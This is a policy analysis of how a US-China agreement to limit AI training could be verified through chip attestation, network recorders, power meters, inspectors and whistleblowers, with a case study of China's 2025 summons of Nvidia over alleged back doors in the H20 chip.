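Power meters can help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 operations on the example cluster, they could leave no more than 0.29 percent of chip time unexplained, or up to 29 percent if the limit were 10^26. But readings taken a thousand times a second can leak the data a chip is processing, according to Harack and colleagues, so the inspecting side should receive only totals or averages.

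Some chips can already report what program they are running. Nvidia's H100 signs a statement about its program with a secret digital key stored in the chip, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. This process is called remote attestation. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps code and data hidden even from the owner of the data center. However, Nvidia didn't design the H100's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a government would have the time and equipment to attempt them.

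Attestation also requires trust in whoever made the chip. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to inspect them all without destroying the chip. China is already suspicious of American chips, and the United States would be unlikely to trust Huawei's. Engineers can build network recorders from older, simpler chips that both sides can examine, but these chips may be too slow for the busiest links.

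A zero-knowledge proof would make the shared site unnecessary. It proves mathematically that a statement is true, such as "this run used fewer than 10^26 operations", without revealing anything else. But producing one takes too much extra computing to be practical for large models.

### Should an agreement rely on equipment or people?

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification and think each one, fully developed, could be enough for verification on its own. Three use equipment: security features in chips, network recorders, and sensors combined with re-running computations. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They considered only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so a smaller project could escape notice.

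The two reports differ on how much to expect from people. Harack and colleagues would not make an agreement depend on staff reporting violations, because a host can hide employees who know about a violation or hire only loyal ones. Baker and colleagues also consider the value of interviews and whistleblowing unclear, but say governments could set them up fairly quickly. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. An agreement signed next year would therefore have to rely mostly on people.

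Whistleblowing would be especially hard to arrange in China. An engineer in Hangzhou who reported a violation to Americans would be passing sensitive information abroad, and might be prosecuted under the espionage and export laws described earlier. Beijing would have to exempt such reports, and the engineer would have to trust the exemption. An American engineer would probably be in less danger, but might not want to report an employer to Beijing.

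### What people would still have to do

Installing the equipment is the job most likely to require the rival's nationals. Each government would worry that the other had tampered with a recorder, and would want its own engineers to examine it. Harack and colleagues suggest fitting separate recorders from the host, the rival and a third party. Only the host's recorder would keep readable copies. If the recorders' cryptographic commitments differed, everyone would know something was wrong.

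American engineers might therefore spend weeks in the Hangzhou data center, and Chinese engineers in Texas. They would see the building's layout and how the machines connect, but Harack and colleagues think a visitor relying on human senses would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. Their judgment is reasonable for a model's secrets, but less so for what a saboteur would want to know.

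Repairs would often bring inspectors back. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Staff can fix many of these by restarting a machine, but some repairs would require breaking a seal while someone the other side trusted watched. A third-country inspector living near the site could do this, because watching a technician swap a chip requires no knowledge of training code.

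Third-country inspectors could also check the seals and cameras, and the rival's officials could compare the photographs from home.

They would also be the best choice for counting chips in China, where an American might use the serial numbers to trace smuggling. If American inspectors did the counting, the company could limit what they learned by giving them a cryptographic commitment to each entry in its inventory, then revealing only the entries for the racks they picked at random. The inspectors would see a few hundred serial numbers instead of 100,000.

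People may also have to review the records when the automated checks are inconclusive. Harack and colleagues would let human assessors into the shared site to read selected material and report only a yes or no. The assessors might then have to avoid government and AI company jobs for several years. Specialists from the United States, China or a third country could do this work, but few good engineers would accept those terms without generous pay.

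Recorders and meters cannot find undeclared data centers. IFP would leave that search mainly to intelligence agencies, which would use satellites, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales. Scher and Thiergart expect following chips from the factory to work better than looking for buildings, because many small sites can train a model together. Each country's intelligence officers would do this work from outside. If they found a suspicious building, a third-country team could enter it, as in a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, perhaps with an observer from the accusing state.

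Military sites are harder still, because American law would keep a Chinese inspector out of a classified hall. Harack and colleagues suggest building small data centers inside shipping containers. Engineers from both sides would inspect a container at a shared facility. Its owner could then move it to a secret location while its sensors kept reporting, so Chinese engineers would never have to enter the hall. The idea is speculative, and a broken chip might mean bringing the whole container back.

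### Progress in 2026

IFP's optimistic count is that barely 50 people worldwide work in this field. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a small group of engineers. But some of them have moved from writing papers to building hardware. The engineering firm Amodo is using a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to build a trial system that records network traffic and re-runs samples. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer has erased its memory.

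Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team chooses the tests, tries to defeat the equipment there, and publishes both failures and successes. This is a good arrangement because a company selling such devices would be tempted to choose easy tests.

The July letter asking Washington for tools to pace AI development had broad support inside the companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among those who signed. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signers and names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. IFP points out that the letter is general enough to cover many policies. Signing it doesn't commit a company to fitting recorders in its own data centers.

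The cost of hardware is an obstacle. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster tens of millions. IFP wants the US government and industry to form a consortium that would share equipment, award prizes and build a trial data center. It also proposes a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which in the 1960s funded work on detecting Soviet nuclear tests.

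*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic modelling paper published in November, suggests that cheaper monitoring would help an agreement last. It assumes that both countries pause development but keep adding chips. A country that cheated could then catch up faster each month, so the other would need to monitor more closely. In the main example, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed values, and the model leaves out the harm from exposing secrets, which devices might reduce even more than the cost of monitoring.

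In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a non-specialist's overview, David (in Somerville) argues that if governments agreed to pause training now, without such tools, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed closed. Better tools would let the data centers reopen. An inspector of any nationality could confirm that a data center was switched off, but few companies would accept the closure.

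Government interest has so far focused on simpler steps. In September, the United States proposed an incident alert system to China, and the proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. IFP wants the two governments to use their AI dialogue to discuss which verification tools they would accept, and whether each would check the other directly or use a third party.

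IFP concedes that American government involvement could make other countries trust the tools less, but thinks speed matters more. That seems the wrong priority for an agreement with China, because a device is useless if Beijing refuses to install it, even if it is ready early. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds a flaw. Chinese engineers could then examine the devices before the two governments agree on anything.

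## The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip and trust in foreign hardware

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its security, and it might let the chip report on its users. The dispute did not involve an AI agreement, but it gives some idea of whether China would accept monitoring hardware more readily than foreign inspectors.

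### From a smuggling bill to a summons

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and made it slow enough to stay within American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

Congress was more worried about faster chips that smugglers were taking to China. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told Reuters that month that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks.

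One kind of location check relies on the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its own secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be no more than

200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometers away.

Suppose a chip is licensed for a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and the computer checking its location is in nearby Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 kilometers of that computer. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing or require a way to switch it off.

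China's regulator treated tracking and shutdown as parts of one threat. It summoned Nvidia on 31 July, about two weeks after Washington cleared the H20 for sale. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already "mature". The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), to submit proof.

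Nvidia denied in a statement to the Associated Press, carried by LatestLY, that its chips had back doors for remote access or control. Days later it also argued against adding any, saying there was no such thing as a "good" secret back door because hackers could use one too (Export Compliance Daily (2025)).

By 12 August, despite the denial, Chinese authorities had sent a range of companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices discouraged its use most strongly for government and national security work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

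### The missing evidence

The regulator published no test results, suspicious code or photographs of an altered chip. The two grounds it gave were about what American politicians wanted and what Nvidia could build. Neither showed that the H20 contained a back door, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one since.

The regulator had a point about technical feasibility. Nvidia representatives told Foster privately that the company could meet the bill's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Foster remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the same measures "potentially infeasible".

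Nvidia could hardly have proved that the H20 had no back door. Nobody can check every transistor in an advanced chip, so whatever documents Nvidia handed over, the regulator could reply that the back door was somewhere else. A government that wants to reject a foreign chip can therefore make this accusation easily and maintain it indefinitely.

Beijing had other reasons to reject the H20. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said on television that July that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, a remark that angered Chinese leaders, according to a later Financial Times report. The focus on government work suggests that the security concern was at least partly real, because a state that cared only about helping Huawei would have had less reason to single out that work. But nobody outside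 the Chinese government can say how much each motive mattered.

### Location checks since the summons

American lawmakers kept pressing for location checks. In August 2025 Huizenga filed an amendment that would have required them on covered chips within a year of its becoming law (House Rules Committee, 2025). In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to China. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A new version of Huizenga's amendment in June began with a government study of which security mechanisms would be reliable and how to encourage companies to adopt them (House Rules Committee, 2026).

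In July, supporters expected the Senate to attach the act to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. In mid-November it was still under consideration. In the new year, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. Chinese officials who feared in 2025 that tracking would lead to remote control could fairly cite that plan as evidence.

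Nvidia meanwhile released its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as optional software for customers to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, and customers can use the results in Commerce Department audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips. Three days after Nvidia announced the requirement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

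Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites to confirm that its products are still there. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner points out that the Chip Security Act would also allow physical checks as an alternative to software. So neither Nvidia nor Congress expects software to replace visits entirely, even for a task as simple as locating a chip.

Some Americans share part of the Chinese objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that compulsory location checks would create weaknesses that attackers could exploit in the United States and allied countries. The warning is fair for a rushed design, but a check in which the chip only signs a reply to a timed message adds much less risk than a remote switch.

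### The H200 and the detour through America

China was also worried about the more powerful H200. But in January 2026, when Washington eased its rules on selling the chip, Beijing cleared three of China's largest technology companies to buy it. This suggests that back doors were not its only concern, since Nvidia makes both chips.

By May the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. None had arrived when Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) came out on 25 May. Trump said China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan commentary also blamed the American conditions. The required testing in the United States heightened Chinese fears that someone would tamper with the chips on the way. Accepting the conditions could also look like accepting Washington's authority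 over the supply chain.

The fear of tampering in transit has some basis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment bound for foreign customers and installed spying devices in it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China, and that in at least one case the trackers were inside the servers themselves. The trackers targeted smugglers, and there is no public sign that the United States put any in chips sold legally to China. But these cases could easily lead a Chinese security official to worry about tampering during the laboratory stop.

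China was also in a position to wait. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped in the country in 2025, according to the same commentary.

### What Americans fear in Chinese parts

A similar dispute began in the United States in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on Super Micro circuit boards used in servers at Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. As with the H20, the accusation did lasting damage without evidence that outsiders could examine.

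In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who took apart Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries had found communication devices that the product documents did not list. Data centers use large batteries for backup power, so the finding matters to them too. But Reuters did not name the manufacturers, and an undocumented radio could be there for maintenance rather than sabotage.

Chinese parts also carry data inside American AI data centers. Companies such as Innolight make many of the optical transceivers there, the small plugs that turn electrical signals into light so that chips can communicate over fiber. Bloomberg reported that in October 2025 the Pentagon's deputy secretary told Congress that Innolight belonged on the Pentagon's list of companies that help the Chinese military. A network recorder for an AI agreement would attach to the same cables, and Washington would be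 at least as suspicious of a Chinese-made recorder as it is of Chinese transceivers.

Congress has been restricting federal purchases of Chinese chips. From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, or from two Chinese memory-chip makers. In July 2026 the House voted to bar the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese-made silicon carbide chips, which handle high voltages (Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026)). The measure's sponsor also wants to build an American supply chain and counter Chinese subsidies, so security and industrial policy are as hard to separate in Washington as in Beijing.

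### Why a device is harder to watch than a person

Foreign chips are harder to supervise than foreign inspectors. An escort can follow an inspector through a building, stop them at a door and send them home, but nobody can follow a signal through a chip. A flaw in a common chip design also exists in every copy, while a dishonest inspector sees only one site. A government that stops trusting the chips in a cluster may have to replace all of them.

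The host therefore has to trust the people who controlled the device before it arrived. The designer could hide a weakness in the plans. The factory could depart from the plans, someone could swap parts during shipping, and the installer could connect the device to the wrong cable. Even after installation, a software update can change a device that both sides have examined. An agreement would need to ban updates or require both governments to approve each one.

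A device does have the great advantage that both sides can examine it before it handles any secret data, which nobody can do with an engineer's memory or loyalties.

### Four ways to build trust in a device

Open designs would require no visitors, because engineers could study the published plans at home. They would learn how the device works and perhaps how to fool it, but nothing about any company's models. Publication wouldn't work for the AI chips themselves, because Nvidia would have to give away its most valuable designs and Washington would forbid it. Engineers also couldn't tell from the plans whether a factory had followed them.

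Under **joint manufacture**, engineers from both countries would watch each production step and then seal the finished devices together. They would learn how the factory operates, which would be unacceptable at a plant making the newest chips but would matter much less at one making older chips, which China already produces in large numbers. A third country could host the factory. In a smaller version of joint manufacture, British and Norwegian scientists worked together from 2007 to develop a device for nuclear disarmament inspections. It measured the radiation from a container but showed only a red or green light, to keep the secret measurement from the inspectors. However, Britain and Norway are allies, and neither had much reason to sabotage the work.

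Installing separate devices, as Harack and colleagues propose for network recorders, would put each side's engineers inside the other's data centers, where they would see the layout and cabling. The host would worry more about the device they left behind, because a rival's recorder on the cables is what Beijing feared in the H20.

The host can control what leaves the building, though. Suppose the rival's recorder sends out one 32-byte fingerprint of the traffic each second through a line that the host controls. At that rate it would take about 1,000 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model:

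10^12 ÷ 32 ≈ 3.1 × 10^10 seconds, or about 990 years.

The line could still carry 2.8 megabytes a day, enough for a great deal of training code. To keep code from leaking this way, the host's own recorder could calculate the same fingerprints and release only those that match. A dishonest recorder then couldn't hide anything else in its messages, provided that the calculation uses no random numbers. The host would also have to shield the device to block radio transmissions.

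**Taking apart random units** would test whether the devices match their plans. Suppose a data center needs 1,000 recorders and the maker supplies 2,000. The suspicious side picks 1,000 at random to take apart, and the rest go into the building. If the maker has rigged ten, the chance that all ten escape is about

(1/2)^10, or one in 1,024.

A single rigged recorder would escape detection half the time, so the system should tolerate a few bad ones. The engineers could do the work in their own country and would learn only about the recorder. Someone from their side would still have to choose the units and watch the others until installation, because the maker could otherwise swap them.

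Taking a chip apart is useful only if engineers can interpret what they find. In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, then compared the files with microscope images of the chips. They found 37 of the changes. All three misses were on the newest chip, which was made with a process more than a decade old. The method looks promising for a recorder built from old, simple chips, but it offers little help with an H200, whose parts are far smaller and whose design is secret.

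### Imposed devices and agreed ones

The location checks at issue in the H20 dispute were one-sided. Americans proposed them to enforce American export limits, and an American company would have built them into its own chips. China had no say in the design and would have received no information about American data centers in return. Its refusal is strong evidence that it would reject a device that Washington imposed as a condition of sale, but much weaker evidence that it would reject a recorder that both countries had designed, built and installed in each other's data centers.

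Agreeing on a device wouldn't solve the problem if it were part of an American or Huawei chip, because the other side couldn't fully examine the chip. The H20 dispute is therefore most damaging to proposals that depend on security features inside existing chips.

In 2025, China was no more willing to accept American hardware than American inspectors. It discouraged purchases of the H20 over a feature that nobody had shown to exist, while it continued to admit American audit inspectors. Those inspectors saw nothing as sensitive as a training cluster, but they worked under an agreement whose terms China had negotiated, and Chinese officials could be in the room with them. China would need the same safeguards for a verification device, and it could get them only if its own engineers helped design, build and install the device.
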